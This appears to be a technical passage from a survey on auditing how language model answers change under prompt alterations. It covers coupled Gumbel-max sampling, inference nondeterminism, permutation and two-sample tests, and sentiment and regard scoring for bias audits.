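Each U(w) is an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution. A computer generates one by drawing a uniform random number u between 0 and 1 and calculating −ln(−ln u). With this noise, token w is chosen with probability exactly p(w), so the method gives each token the same probability as ordinary temperature sampling.

To couple two prompts, the auditor reuses the values of U(w) for the altered prompt and replaces only the probabilities, so generating the second answer adds no new randomness. Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at each step and regenerate the numbers from it, because storing a number for every token in the vocabulary at every step would take a lot of memory.

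In their two-token example, token A has probability 0.6 and token B 0.4, and changing the input moves these to 0.7 and 0.3. Independent draws differ with probability 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46. With coupling, the token chosen depends only on L = U(A) − U(B). Before the change, A is chosen when L is above ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.41. After it, A is chosen when L is above ln(0.3/0.7) ≈ −0.85. The two draws therefore differ only when L falls between these values, and the switch is always from B to A. This happens 10% of the time, which is exactly the probability that moved from B to A.

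A never turns into B here because the method has a property called *counterfactual stability*. Suppose the original prompt, with probabilities p, produced token a. After the altered prompt, with probabilities q, a different token b can take its place only if b's probability grew by a larger factor:

q(b) / p(b) > q(a) / p(a)

In the listeria table, switching from men to women multiplies the probability of "miscarriage" by 20, "meningitis" by 1, "sepsis" by 0.67 and "death" by 0.53. A run that gives "meningitis" for men can therefore give only "meningitis" or "miscarriage" for women, and a run that gives "sepsis" for men cannot give "death" for women.

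Coupling also reduces the number of samples an auditor needs. Let R be 1 if the original prompt yields A and 0 otherwise, and let R′ be the same score for the altered prompt. A formula that Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, derived for comparing models applies equally to two prompts:

Var(R − R′, independent) = Var(R − R′, coupled) + 2 · Cov(R, R′)

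The covariance is calculated under coupling. In the example, the variance is 0.45 with independent draws and 0.09 with coupled ones. Estimating the ten-point gap with a standard error of three points takes 500 independent pairs but only 100 coupled pairs. The expected gap is the same either way, because coupling changes which answers are paired but not the distribution of answers to each prompt. Coupled pairs need paired significance tests because the two answers in a pair are not independent.

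### How long the coupling lasts

The coupling weakens over the course of an answer. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, write a story about Captain Lyra's search for a magical island. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With new random numbers, the story diverged from the original after a few tokens. With the original random numbers, the next sentence was identical and the one after it began the same way, but the ending changed from Lyra losing everything to Maeve getting back her lost love.

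Renaming the ship or replacing "sea" with "blue" also changed the plot, so coupling does not separate the effect of a name from the effect of any rewording. Deleting the word "trusty" changed only the last few words.

Once the two answers differ, each new token depends on a different context. The noise can also become misaligned, because it is tied to position in the answer. If the second answer has one extra token, every later token is sampled with the noise used for a different token in the first.

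Even so, Chatzi and colleagues found that some similarity persists. They took answers to 2,000 questions from real chats, replaced one token at a random place in each, and regenerated what followed. They did this twice per answer, for Llama and for Ministral-8B-Instruct, an open model from Mistral. Reusing the original noise kept the continuations closer to the originals than fresh noise did, as measured by edit distance, the number of edits that turn one text into the other. This also held under top-k and top-p sampling, common settings that restrict the draw to the most likely tokens, although these settings no longer guarantee counterfactual stability.

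### Why a shared seed can fail

Setting the same random seed for both runs isn't always enough to couple them, because a seed fixes only the sequence of random numbers, not which token each number goes to. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, a model's answer names blue as its favourite colour and then mentions the sea. To find out how the model would have continued after "purple", an auditor gives it the answer up to that point, with "purple" in place of "blue", and has it generate the rest. With the same seed, the software restarts the sequence, so the token after "purple" gets the random numbers that originally went to the first token of the answer.

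Two prompts of different lengths cause the same problem in any software that counts positions from the start of the prompt. Tying the noise to the position in the answer fixes this. A shared seed is enough when both runs start at the first answer token and draw their random numbers in the same order. Corvelo Benz and colleagues rely on this when they give one prompt to several models. On a server that generates many answers at once, the order of the draws can depend on the other requests. *BlockLock* (2026) describes a system that avoids this by attaching the random number generator's state to the request instead of to its slot in the batch.

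### Different answers at temperature zero

A served model's answers can vary even without random sampling. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In standard floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which they add numbers. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), variation in batch size is the main reason the same prompt gets different answers at temperature zero. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, which the user can't see or control.

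An AI company asked the open model Qwen3-235B for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the company rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the arithmetic, all 1,000 responses were the same. The new software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the better of its two versions took 42 seconds to do a job that had taken 26.

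Such switches happen when two tokens are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small Qwen model's top choices when it processed texts alone and in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%, and in every case the logits of the two leading tokens were less than 0.05 apart, as they are for probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40. They cite rates of 0.3% to 1.3% for larger models.

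These rates add up over a long answer, since one changed token can change everything after it. In their experiments, 53.8% of answers to school maths problems differed somewhere between the two batch sizes before they trained the model to avoid near-ties. The effect can also disappear at some text lengths. With 512-token texts, batching made no difference at any of the three batch sizes they tried, but with 384-token texts it disturbed about 54% of steps at two of them. An auditor who checked only the longer texts would wrongly conclude that the system was deterministic.

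*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that rounding also matters above temperature zero, because it shifts the token probabilities themselves. In coupled sampling, a tiny shift can change the sampled token when the two highest totals of log-probability and noise are nearly equal. A simple control is to run the unaltered prompt twice with the same noise, under the same conditions as the real comparison. Any differences between those two answers come from the server. For exact replay, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends recording details such as the model and tokenizer revisions, the serving software and version, the numerical precision, the cache state and the batch policy.

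### Changing the sex of invented people

Chatzi and colleagues also used coupling to look for bias. They asked Llama and Ministral for census records of fictional people. Each record listed, in order, the person's age, sex, citizenship, race, ethnicity, family details, occupation, income and education. After removing people with no income, they had 114 records from Llama and 158 from Ministral. They then changed a person's sex or race and had the model regenerate everything after that field with the original random numbers.

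Changing the sex in a record can affect income in two ways. The model may write a different income directly, or it may first write a different occupation, which then leads to a different income. The *total effect* includes both, so the researchers measured it by letting the model rewrite everything after the changed word. The *direct effect* excludes changes that happen through occupation and the other entries. To measure it, they kept all the original entries before income except sex and let the model rewrite the record from income onwards. The total effect is closer to Kusner and colleagues' counterfactual fairness, which keeps fixed only what does not depend on the protected attribute.

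With a language model, the division into direct and indirect effects depends on the order of the text. Age comes before sex in these records, so changing the sex cannot change the age. Education comes after income, so sex cannot affect income through education either. If the prompt had asked for education before income, some of what counted as a direct effect might have become indirect.

In Llama's original records, men and women had identical median incomes. Yet when Chatzi and colleagues changed men to women in the records, most incomes stayed the same or fell, and when they changed women to men, most stayed the same or rose. Both the direct and the total effect showed this pattern, though the total effect varied more from person to person. The researchers describe the effects as moderate in size.

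The equal medians do not contradict this. The invented men and women may have differed in age, for example, and a median gives little information about the rest of a distribution. Changing one person's sex while keeping the age and the noise the same gives a closer comparison.

The results for race came mainly from Ministral. Changing a person's race from Asian American to another race lowered the level of education the model gave them, while changing it from Native American or Pacific Islander raised it. Changing Asian Americans to Black also shifted their occupations from science and technology towards the humanities.

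With enough records, an auditor could find the same average shifts using independent random numbers. Using the same random numbers for both inputs makes the shifts easier to detect among 114 people. The records also reflect the models' descriptions of American society, which are different from how the models would treat a real applicant. A lower income for an invented woman may reproduce a pay gap in the model's training data.

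### Comparing models on the same noise

Corvelo Benz and colleagues, who include several of the census researchers, applied the idea to two models answering the same prompt. They motivate this by comparing two identical copies of one model. The copies always give the same answer when they are sampled with the same random numbers, but when they are sampled independently their answers sometimes differ, and it may take many samples to establish that neither is better.

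The main experiments used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and three compressed copies of the largest. On multiple-choice questions about computer science, comparing the two smallest models to a given accuracy took 40% fewer samples with coupling. For very similar models, such as an original and its compressed copy, the reduction reached 75%. For very different models it was close to zero, because their scores were hardly correlated even with the same random numbers.

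Among pairs of Qwen models, coupling saved at least 10% of samples for about 40% of pairs on the computer science questions, 61% on maths problems and 32% on programming tasks. The multiple-choice and maths answers were only a letter or a number, so those results give little idea of the saving for a long medical answer. The programming tasks are closer to that case, and coupling helped least often there. But two versions of a prompt that differ by a word may produce more similar probabilities than two different models do. The experiments did not measure the saving for such prompts.

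Coupling can also change rankings. Corvelo Benz and colleagues construct an example with three models and two prompts, each of which has one good and one bad answer:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good answer, prompt 1 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Chance of a good answer, prompt 2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Average win rate, independent | 0.155 | 0.157 | 0.162 |
| Average win rate, coupled | 0.053 | 0.023 | 0.030 |

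The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a model's answer beats another model's. In this example, models 1, 2 and 3 have average chances of 0.70, 0.69 and 0.695 of giving a good answer. Independent sampling ranks model 3 first and model 1 last, while coupling ranks model 1 first and model 2 last, which matches the averages. The rankings differ because the win rate gives no credit for ties, and coupling turns many wins and losses into ties. If a tie counted as half a win, both methods would give the same ranking in this example.

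In practice, coupling changed the results only slightly. GPT-4o judged the Llama models' answers to 500 questions from real chats, with ten seeds per question. The 8-billion-parameter model and its 8-bit compressed copy tied for first place under independent sampling, with win rates of 0.386 and 0.383, but the original came first under coupling, with 0.367 against 0.356. The other four places did not change. Coupling also separated tied models in the Qwen and Mistral families, without reversing any clear ordering.

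### The sampler affects the flip rate

Like a win rate, a flip rate counts pairs of answers, so it depends on how the sampler pairs them. The table below shows how often the next token would differ between men and women in the listeria example. In every row, the chance of "miscarriage" is 1% for men and 20% for women.

| How the two tokens are drawn | Share of pairs that differ |
|---|---|
| Independently | 67% |
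| Inverse transform sampling, "miscarriage" first | 47% |
| Inverse transform sampling, "miscarriage" last | 29% |
| Gumbel-max | 28% |
| Maximal coupling | 19% |

Inverse transform sampling arranges the tokens in a fixed order along a line from 0 to 1, gives each a stretch as long as its probability, and picks the token where a uniform random number lands. The flip rate depends on this order, which has nothing to do with how the model treats women. Moving "miscarriage" from the end of the line to the start raises the rate from 29% to 47%. Maximal coupling makes the tokens sampled for the two prompts match as often as their probabilities allow. It satisfies counterfactual stability, as Gumbel-max does, but the two methods can give different results for individual runs. "Meningitis" has a probability of 50% after both prompts. Under maximal coupling, every run that gives "meningitis" for men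 also gives it for women, whereas under Gumbel-max about 16% of the runs that give "meningitis" for men give "miscarriage" for women.

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects more fundamentally to this approach. To learn what a model might have answered to a different prompt, one can run it on that prompt. On this view, the first answer gives no information about the second, because developers intend sampling to be pure chance and its inner workings are not part of the model. Requiring counterfactual stability therefore biases the second answer towards the first. If 1,000 answers are equally likely after both prompts, stability forces the second answer to equal the first, whereas an ordinary second run could produce any of them.

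Beckers accepts that this bias is useful for some purposes, such as comparing models with fewer samples. However, it hinders the search for small prompt changes that lead to very different answers. For an auditor who wants to know whether the change had any effect, stability gives the right result in the example with 1,000 answers. The two distributions are identical, yet independent draws would differ 99.9% of the time.

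Gumbel-max also has effects that stability does not require. In another of Beckers's examples, three answers have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 under the original prompt, and the model produces the second. Under the altered prompt, the second answer is impossible, and the first and third have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Reusing the noise from the original run changes these probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65, although stability permits both answers and gives no reason to favour either.

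Chatzi and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They acknowledge that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application, and they repeated their edit-distance experiment on Llama with inverse transform sampling, which does not guarantee stability. Answers with shared noise were again closer to the originals than answers with fresh noise, though not as close as with Gumbel-max, so the similarity does not depend entirely on stability. But this does not answer Beckers's main point, because inverse transform sampling also lets the first answer influence the second, and the model's probabilities do not determine which sampler is right.

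The dispute matters to an auditor only for some results. The difference between the share of men's answers that mention miscarriage and the share of women's answers that do has the same expected value under every sampler in the table. But a claim about an individual, such as that one invented man would have earned less as a woman, depends on the sampler. So does a flip rate, which is hard to interpret unless the auditor reports how they paired the answers.

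Another difficulty is that coupling favours the same token even when its meaning has changed. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a game in which a model meets a bear and chooses option 2, to hide. In a second scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to confront it. Reusing the random numbers makes option 2 more likely again, although the cautious choice now has a different number. An audit that reorders numbered options between prompts would have the same problem.

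Their alternative classifies what the original answer meant and then favours answers to the altered prompt with a similar meaning. They tested it on 250 short biographies by GPT-2-XL, an old OpenAI model, after shifting the model's internal activity from a male to a female subject. The person's profession changed in 40% of cases with token-level coupling and in 4% with the new method. However, the new method treats the profession as something to preserve, so the lower figure is not evidence that gender had little influence on it. An auditor testing whether gender affects profession would suppress that effect by using this method.

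## Statistical tests on repeated samples

Coupled sampling requires control over the random numbers, which interfaces that return only text rarely offer. Without it, an auditor can draw many answers to each prompt and apply the permutation test that Rauba and colleagues propose. Their procedure, *distribution-based perturbation analysis*, needs only the model's answers and a way to score how similar the answers are.

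### From two sets of answers to a p-value

The auditor draws k answers to the original prompt and k to the altered one, all independently, and computes an embedding of each. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings u and v:

s(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The auditor then builds two sets of scores. P₀ holds the similarity of every pair of answers to the original prompt, k(k−1)/2 scores in all, and shows how much the answers vary anyway. P₁ holds the similarity of every original answer to every altered one, which makes k² scores. If the alteration had no effect, the two sets should look alike. The effect size ω is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

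ω = JSD(P₀, P₁)

Exact similarity scores rarely repeat, so in practice the auditor must first group them into bins, and the bin width affects ω.

The p-value comes from a *permutation test*. The auditor pools all 2k answers, deals them at random into two groups of k, recomputes ω, and repeats this B times:

p = (1 + number of reshuffles with ω at least as large as the real one) / (1 + B)

Adding 1 to both parts counts the real arrangement as one of the possible ones, so p can never be zero.

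Suppose there are five listeria answers for men and five for women, with a similarity of 0.90 between any two answers from the same group and 0.70 between any two from different groups. P₀ and P₁ then have no values in common, and ω is 1, its maximum. If one man's answer and one woman's answer switch groups, 6 of the 10 scores in P₀ and 8 of the 25 in P₁ are 0.90, and ω drops to 0.06. There are 252 ways to split ten answers into a first and second group of five. Only the real split and the same split with the two groups swapped give an ω of 1, so the p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008.

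### Why the test reshuffles answers

The test reshuffles answers rather than similarity scores because each answer contributes to several scores. In this example, ten answers produce 35 scores. Suppose the prompt has no effect and one of the five original answers happens to be a refusal. The refusal lowers 4 of the 10 scores in P₀ but only 5 of the 25 in P₁, so the two sets differ by chance. Reshuffling scores would treat those nine low scores as nine separate observations, whereas reshuffling answers keeps them together and counts the refusal once. There would also be more than 180 million ways to divide the scores, so ten answers could yield a p-value close to zero.

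In *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, which presented the first version of the method, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024) made this mistake by permuting the similarity sets. They reported that harmless paraphrases significantly changed the answers of GPT-3.5 in 5% of cases, GPT-4 in 15% and a small model for writing image prompts in 45%. Those shares may be too high because the p-values ignored the correlation between scores.

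Reshuffling answers still assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that if the alteration has no effect, any answer is equally likely to have come from either prompt. Collecting all the answers to the original prompt on Monday and all those to the altered prompt on Tuesday can violate this assumption, since the provider may have updated the model overnight. Alternating between the prompts avoids the problem.

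### Few answers, many tests

With k = 5, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/252, or about 0.004. It reaches that minimum only if the real arrangement gives a larger ω than its mirror image, which can happen when the answers to one prompt vary more than the answers to the other.

That is low enough for one test at the usual 5% level, but an audit may cover many perturbations. If it runs 20 independent tests on perturbations that have no effect, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/20 = 0.0025. With five answers per prompt, no effect is large enough to meet that threshold. With six, there are 924 arrangements and the minimum p-value is about 0.001, but only a nearly perfect separation would pass.

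The number of reshuffles, B, sets another floor on the p-value, 1/(1 + B). This floor is easy to lower because extra reshuffles take only computing time. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026), an audit of seven models on six demographic attributes, used 10,000 reshuffles for each of its 42 tests, which puts the floor at about 0.0001, below the Bonferroni threshold of about 0.001.

More answers cost model calls. Rauba and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the number needed with m tests:

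k ∝ ( (z₁₋α/₂ₘ + z₁₋β) / ω )²

Here α is the overall false-alarm rate, β is the acceptable chance of missing a real effect, and z is the matching quantile of the normal distribution. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, going from one test to 20 multiplies the required number of answers by about 1.9. Halving the effect size quadruples the required number.

### Answering as a doctor or a comedian

Rauba and colleagues tested the method by asking nine models a health question with and without an instruction such as "Act as a doctor". They expected the answers to change for non-medical roles but not for medical ones. The table shows ω for five of the models. For significant effects, the brackets give the level that the p-value fell below.

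| Role | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.41 (0.01) | 0.16 |
| Nurse | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.24 (0.05) | 0.22 |
| Medical practitioner | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.30 (0.05) | 0.18 |
| Medical supervisor | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Comedian | 0.32 (0.001) | 0.24 | 0.36 (0.001) | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Robot from the future | 0.15 | 0.26 (0.05) | 0.31 (0.01) | 0.18 | 0.23 |
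| NeurIPS reviewer | 0.28 (0.01) | 0.28 (0.05) | 0.30 (0.01) | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Child | 0.27 | 0.33 (0.01) | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

For GPT-4, no medical role had a significant effect, but the comedian role and the role of reviewer for NeurIPS, an AI conference, did. Rauba and colleagues conclude that the smaller models show no such pattern and are less robust. Gemma's results support this conclusion, since three medical roles changed its answers significantly and no other role did. Llama's results contradict it, since they fit the expected pattern better than GPT-4's, with significant effects for three of the four non-medical roles and none of the medical ones. Phi-3-mini showed no significant effects, which could mean that its answers were stable or that they varied too much for the test to detect a shift.

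Across all nine models, 11 of 36 comparisons with non-medical roles were significant, against 7 of 36 with medical ones. Chance alone would produce three or four significant results in 72 tests. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.0007, which only the comedian results for GPT-4 and Llama could meet. The study shows that the test can detect a strong role instruction, but it provides weak evidence for ranking models by robustness.

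The effect sizes also need a baseline. Values of ω that were not significant ranged from 0.12 to 0.28, because two small samples differ somewhat even when they come from the same distribution. Other measures can also be above zero when the prompt has not changed. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models that imitate survey respondents, a standardised effect size averaged about 0.09 for 100 respondents when only the run changed. An auditor can estimate this baseline by comparing repeated samples from the unaltered prompt.

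### Changing when it should, and only then

Rauba and colleagues also used the test to score models on advice about heart disease. They described patients by features such as age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking, and asked for recommendations based on the guidelines of NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England. Control perturbations, such as a new name, should not affect the advice. Target perturbations changed the cholesterol level or diabetes status enough to move the patient into a different risk category. For a significance level α, two rates describe a model:

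- The false positive rate is the share of control perturbations with p < α.
- The true positive rate is the share of target perturbations with p < α.

Raising the significance threshold α from 0 to 1 increases the true and false positive rates, which trace a curve. The area under the curve is the probability that a random target perturbation has a lower p-value than a random control perturbation. It is 0.5 for a model that responds to both kinds alike and 1 for one that separates them perfectly. Phi-3-mini was the best model at a false positive rate of 1%, and Mistral-7B was the best at 5%.

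Unlike a plain robustness score, this one penalises a model that ignores the patient's condition. But it doesn't measure whether a change was right, so dropping a needed drug when cholesterol rises counts as a true positive, just as adding it does. The false positive rate also depends on k, since a larger sample can make a tiny effect of the name significant, so models are comparable only if the same number of answers is sampled from each. Rauba and colleagues advise using the area only to compare systems within one set-up.

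Their published sample answers illustrate another weakness of comparing embeddings of whole answers. All four advise the patient, a 70-year-old smoker, to quit or to change his lifestyle, but only two mention cholesterol-lowering drugs. This major difference in treatment is only one item in a list of about five, so it may barely change the embedding, but comparing the answers claim by claim would detect it.

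### What a non-significant result can hide

A non-significant result means that the test found no shift with the embedding and number of answers used. Rauba and colleagues' own checks show how much the result can depend on the embedding. The results above used OpenAI's ada-002 embeddings. When they repeated the persona comparison with three other embedding models, all eight roles had significant effects, including the medical ones. As they point out, the child and the comedian had the largest effects with these models, but the order of the roles was not fully stable. With ada-002, the robot (0.26) had a larger effect than the comedian (0.24) or the doctor (0.21). With Jasper, one of the other models, the comedian scored 0.36, the doctor 0.07 and the robot 0.04.

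Replacing the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the *energy distance* had a similar result, with every role significant. The energy distance compares the answers to different prompts with the variation inside both groups:

E = 2 · (mean distance between groups) − (mean distance within the original group) − (mean distance within the altered group)

The last term matters because ω does not measure variation among the altered answers. Suppose a model gives answer A half the time and answer B half the time after the original prompt, and always gives A after the altered one. Two original answers match half the time, and so do an original and an altered answer. P₀ and P₁ are therefore the same, so ω approaches zero as the auditor collects more answers, even though B has disappeared. If the distance is 0 for matching answers and 1 for different ones, the energy distance is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.5.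 An auditor who prefers ω can detect such cases by running the test again with the prompts swapped.

Prompt length also affects significance. Rauba and colleagues lengthened the health prompt from 100 to 900 tokens, and at 800 and 900 tokens no role had a significant effect. They suggest that long contexts make answers more consistent but less distinctive. The decline was uneven, since at 600 tokens three of the four medical roles had significant effects and the comedian did not. If a changed name has no visible effect in a long medical record, the auditor needs a positive control, such as an added pregnancy, in a record of the same length.

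### Nearly every edit has some effect

Two prompts almost never have exactly the same output distribution, so a test on a large enough sample will usually reject the hypothesis that they do, even when the difference is too small to matter. With coupled sampling, one pair of answers that differs for reasons other than the server's rounding is enough to refute that hypothesis.

Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked a Llama model whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, and then asked about "R.A. Fisher", with full stops. Of the 168,700 answers to each question, 87.0% were "Yes" for the first and 94.8% for the second. One description of the experiment words the second question "Was he a great man?", so the full stops may not explain the whole gap. An auditor would need only about 210 answers per question to detect a gap of that size four times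 out of five.

Their solution is to test the altered prompt against a whole set of harmless rewordings. For yes/no questions, the auditor puts m rewordings to the model r times each and estimates the share of "Yes" for each one, p̂₁ to p̂ₘ. With p̂′ as the share for the altered prompt, the test statistic is the distance to the nearest rewording:

T = min over j of | p̂ⱼ − p̂′ |

The test reports an effect only if T exceeds a tolerance ε. The auditor chooses ε, m and r to fit the budget. Adding rewordings without adding answers weakens the test, because one of the noisy estimates may be close to p̂′ by chance.

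This standard can be too lenient for a fairness audit. Suppose the share of patients a model refers to a specialist varies between 60% and 70% under harmless rewordings of the prompt. If replacing a male name with a female one lowers that share by five points under every wording, the results could still stay within that range, and the audit would miss a systematic effect. Comparing the two names under each wording would reveal it. *Compared to What?* (2026) cautions that even then, a significant result is about the particular texts tested, not the attribute they represent.

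### When many answers share a wording

Comparing names across several wordings requires care, because the results for different names are not independent. Helm and Priebe (2026) studied this in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* using simulated shoppers, each a model with an invented age, job and income. The shoppers read a customer's message and said whether they would want to buy the product. Helm and Priebe split 50 paraphrases of a message about buying sneakers into two halves, to create a case with no real difference, and tested whether the shoppers preferred one half.

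Two standard tests, the sign test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, should have found a preference 5% of the time, but in some configurations they found one more than 80% of the time. Both tests treat each shopper as independent evidence, but an appealing phrase tends to sway many shoppers in the same direction. Adding shoppers therefore made a chance effect of wording look more statistically significant. An audit that puts 50 pairs of names into the same five question templates risks the same error.

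Their alternative treats each paraphrase as the unit of analysis. For each paraphrase j, it averages the difference between the two messages over all shoppers to get dⱼ. It then randomly flips the signs of the dⱼ many times and counts how often the overall average is at least as far from zero as the real one. With five paraphrases there are only 2⁵ = 32 sign patterns, and two of them always give an average exactly as far from zero as the real one. The smallest possible exact p-value is therefore 2/32, or 0.0625, so a test with five paraphrases cannot reach the 5% level. With six, the smallest possible p-value is 0.031. For nearly all of the ten Mistral and Qwen models tested, 20 paraphrases with 5 answers each detected real differences more often than 5 paraphrases with 20 answers each. Part of that advantage comes from the limit on the p-value with five paraphrases.

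### Other tests for two sets of answers

Much of the recent work on two-sample tests has a commercial motive, which is to find out whether a company that sells access to a model has secretly replaced it. The tests carry over to prompts, since they also compare two sets of outputs. Several use the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which is closely related to the energy distance but starts from a similarity function k instead of a distance:

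MMD² = (mean k within one group) + (mean k within the other) − 2 · (mean k between groups)

The choice of k determines which differences the test can detect. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), k depends on the number of positions where two texts have different characters or tokens. This works well for detecting compressed or fine-tuned copies of a model, but it measures wording, not meaning, and it cannot distinguish every pair of different distributions. In *AgentProv* (2026), k is 1 if an AI agent chose the same kind of tool in the same situation and 0 otherwise. This reduces the statistic to the sum of squared differences between two sets of frequencies. An auditor could use it to check whether a customer's name affects how often an agent issues a refund or escalates a complaint, without scoring any prose.

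*Don't Change My View* (2025) describes a test for changes in a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its model. The test compares the average embedding of the answers before and after the change. It covers several questions but reshuffles answers only within each question, so that differences in topic don't count as effects. The test can miss polarisation, because the average embedding may not change if the new prompt replaces moderate answers with equal numbers of extreme ones on both sides.

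*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) uses nearest neighbours instead of averages. The test pools both samples and counts the reference answers whose nearest neighbour is also a reference answer. With 50 answers per group and no real difference, the expected count is 50 × 49/99, or about 25. A much higher count means that the groups occupy different regions. The count's mean and variance under reshuffling have exact formulas, so the test gives an approximate p-value without reshuffling. Zakharov and colleagues tried it on detecting AI-written text and hallucinations, but not on changed prompts.

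If an interface returns token probabilities, the auditor can test them directly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) requests a single token per call, averages the log-probabilities over repeated calls, and applies a permutation test to the difference between the averages. The calls must be repeated because the reported probabilities vary from call to call.

Short answers can be sorted into categories, which are easier to interpret than any embedding. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 50 times per condition to name the best music album ever. At a temperature of 2.0, it named *The Dark Side of the Moon* 82% of the time and *Abbey Road* 18%. When the prompt described the user as female, the split was 98% to 2%. A permutation test on these counts gives p ≈ 0.016. The top answer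 stayed the same, so greedy decoding would probably have missed the shift. At a temperature of 0.8, the same change to the prompt raised the share of *The Dark Side of the Moon* from 90% to 100% (p ≈ 0.06).

Garcia-Lorite and Merino use a tolerance of six percentage points to describe such changes. That is narrow for samples of 50 answers. If the true split is 90% to 10%, two such samples will differ by more than six points about a quarter of the time by chance alone. In their other experiment, sorting the answers also required judgement. When asked to classify a borrower, the model sometimes began with "High risk" and then corrected itself to "Medium risk" in the same answer. Under one prompt, every answer was right when judged by its full text, but some were wrong when judged by the first label.

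### Which words in a prompt matter

All of these tests start with a change that the auditor has chosen. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, instead go through a prompt word by word to find which words most affect the answers. For each word, GPT-4 suggests a few near-synonyms. The method substitutes each synonym into the prompt, draws a set of answers (40 in the sample code), and computes the energy distance between these answers and the answers to the original prompt, with a permutation p-value. It then averages the distances and p-values over the synonyms, and over all places where the word occurs. The output is the prompt with the influential words highlighted.

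In a software contract, "agreement", "California" and "AI software" had the most influence, while "product" and "governed" had little. In a note about a patient with heart failure, none of the five most influential words had a significant effect, which Rauba and colleagues take as a sign of stability. That conclusion is doubtful because they average the p-values of each word's synonyms. If three synonyms have p-values of 0.001, 0.6 and 0.7, the average is 0.43, which is not significant even though the first synonym had a significant effect.

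The choice of synonyms can also distort the scores. In an account of insider trading, GPT-4 replaced "insider" with "internal", "in-house" and "privileged". "In-house trading" is not a crime, so a high score for "insider" could mean that the answers changed because the accusation did. The formal definition of sensitivity divides the change in the answers by the size of the change in the word, but the algorithm omits this division, so words without close synonyms will tend to look more influential.

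Different models ranked the words very differently. The rank correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was 0.14, and the highest between any two of seven models was 0.44. Rauba and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models depend on different words. Sampling noise would also lower the correlations, and comparing the rankings from two runs of the same model would show by how much.

The method also requires many answers. A 60-word note with three synonyms per word and 40 answers per synonym takes 7,200 answers, plus 40 for the original. With 60 words to test, the Bonferroni threshold would be about 0.0008, below 0.002, the smallest p-value that the sample code's 500 reshuffles can resolve. The method is therefore better suited to finding words that deserve a closer look. An auditor who finds that a patient's name ranks high can test that name separately with a larger sample of new answers.

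## Comparing the content of the answers

A significant result from a test on embeddings shows that two sets of answers differ, but not how they differ or whether anyone received worse advice. To find that out, an auditor has to score what the answers contain. The earliest scores measured only the answers' tone.

### Sentiment, regard and toxicity

A sentiment classifier gives a text a score, here from 0 for negative to 1 for positive. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, had GPT-2 continue a sentence beginning "My friend is a baker" 1,000 times, and did the same for an accountant. The continuations about bakers were more positive. They measured the gap with the *Wasserstein-1 distance* between the two distributions of scores, S and S′:

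W₁ = average over τ of | P(S > τ) − P(S′ > τ) |

Here τ is the cut-off above which a text counts as positive, and the average runs over all cut-offs from 0 to 1. The distance for bakers and accountants was 0.13, so the shares of positive continuations differed by 13 percentage points on average. The distance also detects changes that leave the mean unchanged. If half the texts about one group score 0 and half score 1, while every text about another group scores 0.5, both means are 0.5 and W₁ is 0.5.

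Sentiment describes the overall tone of a text, which may not match how the text portrays the people in it. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, found that two popular sentiment analysers rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral. They proposed a different score, *regard*, for how favourably a text presents a group. A sentence about a man known for his kindness who died alone has negative sentiment but positive regard. Human ratings of sentiment and regard correlated at 0.95 in sentences about a person's reputation and at 0.70 in sentences about jobs, which contain fewer emotional words.

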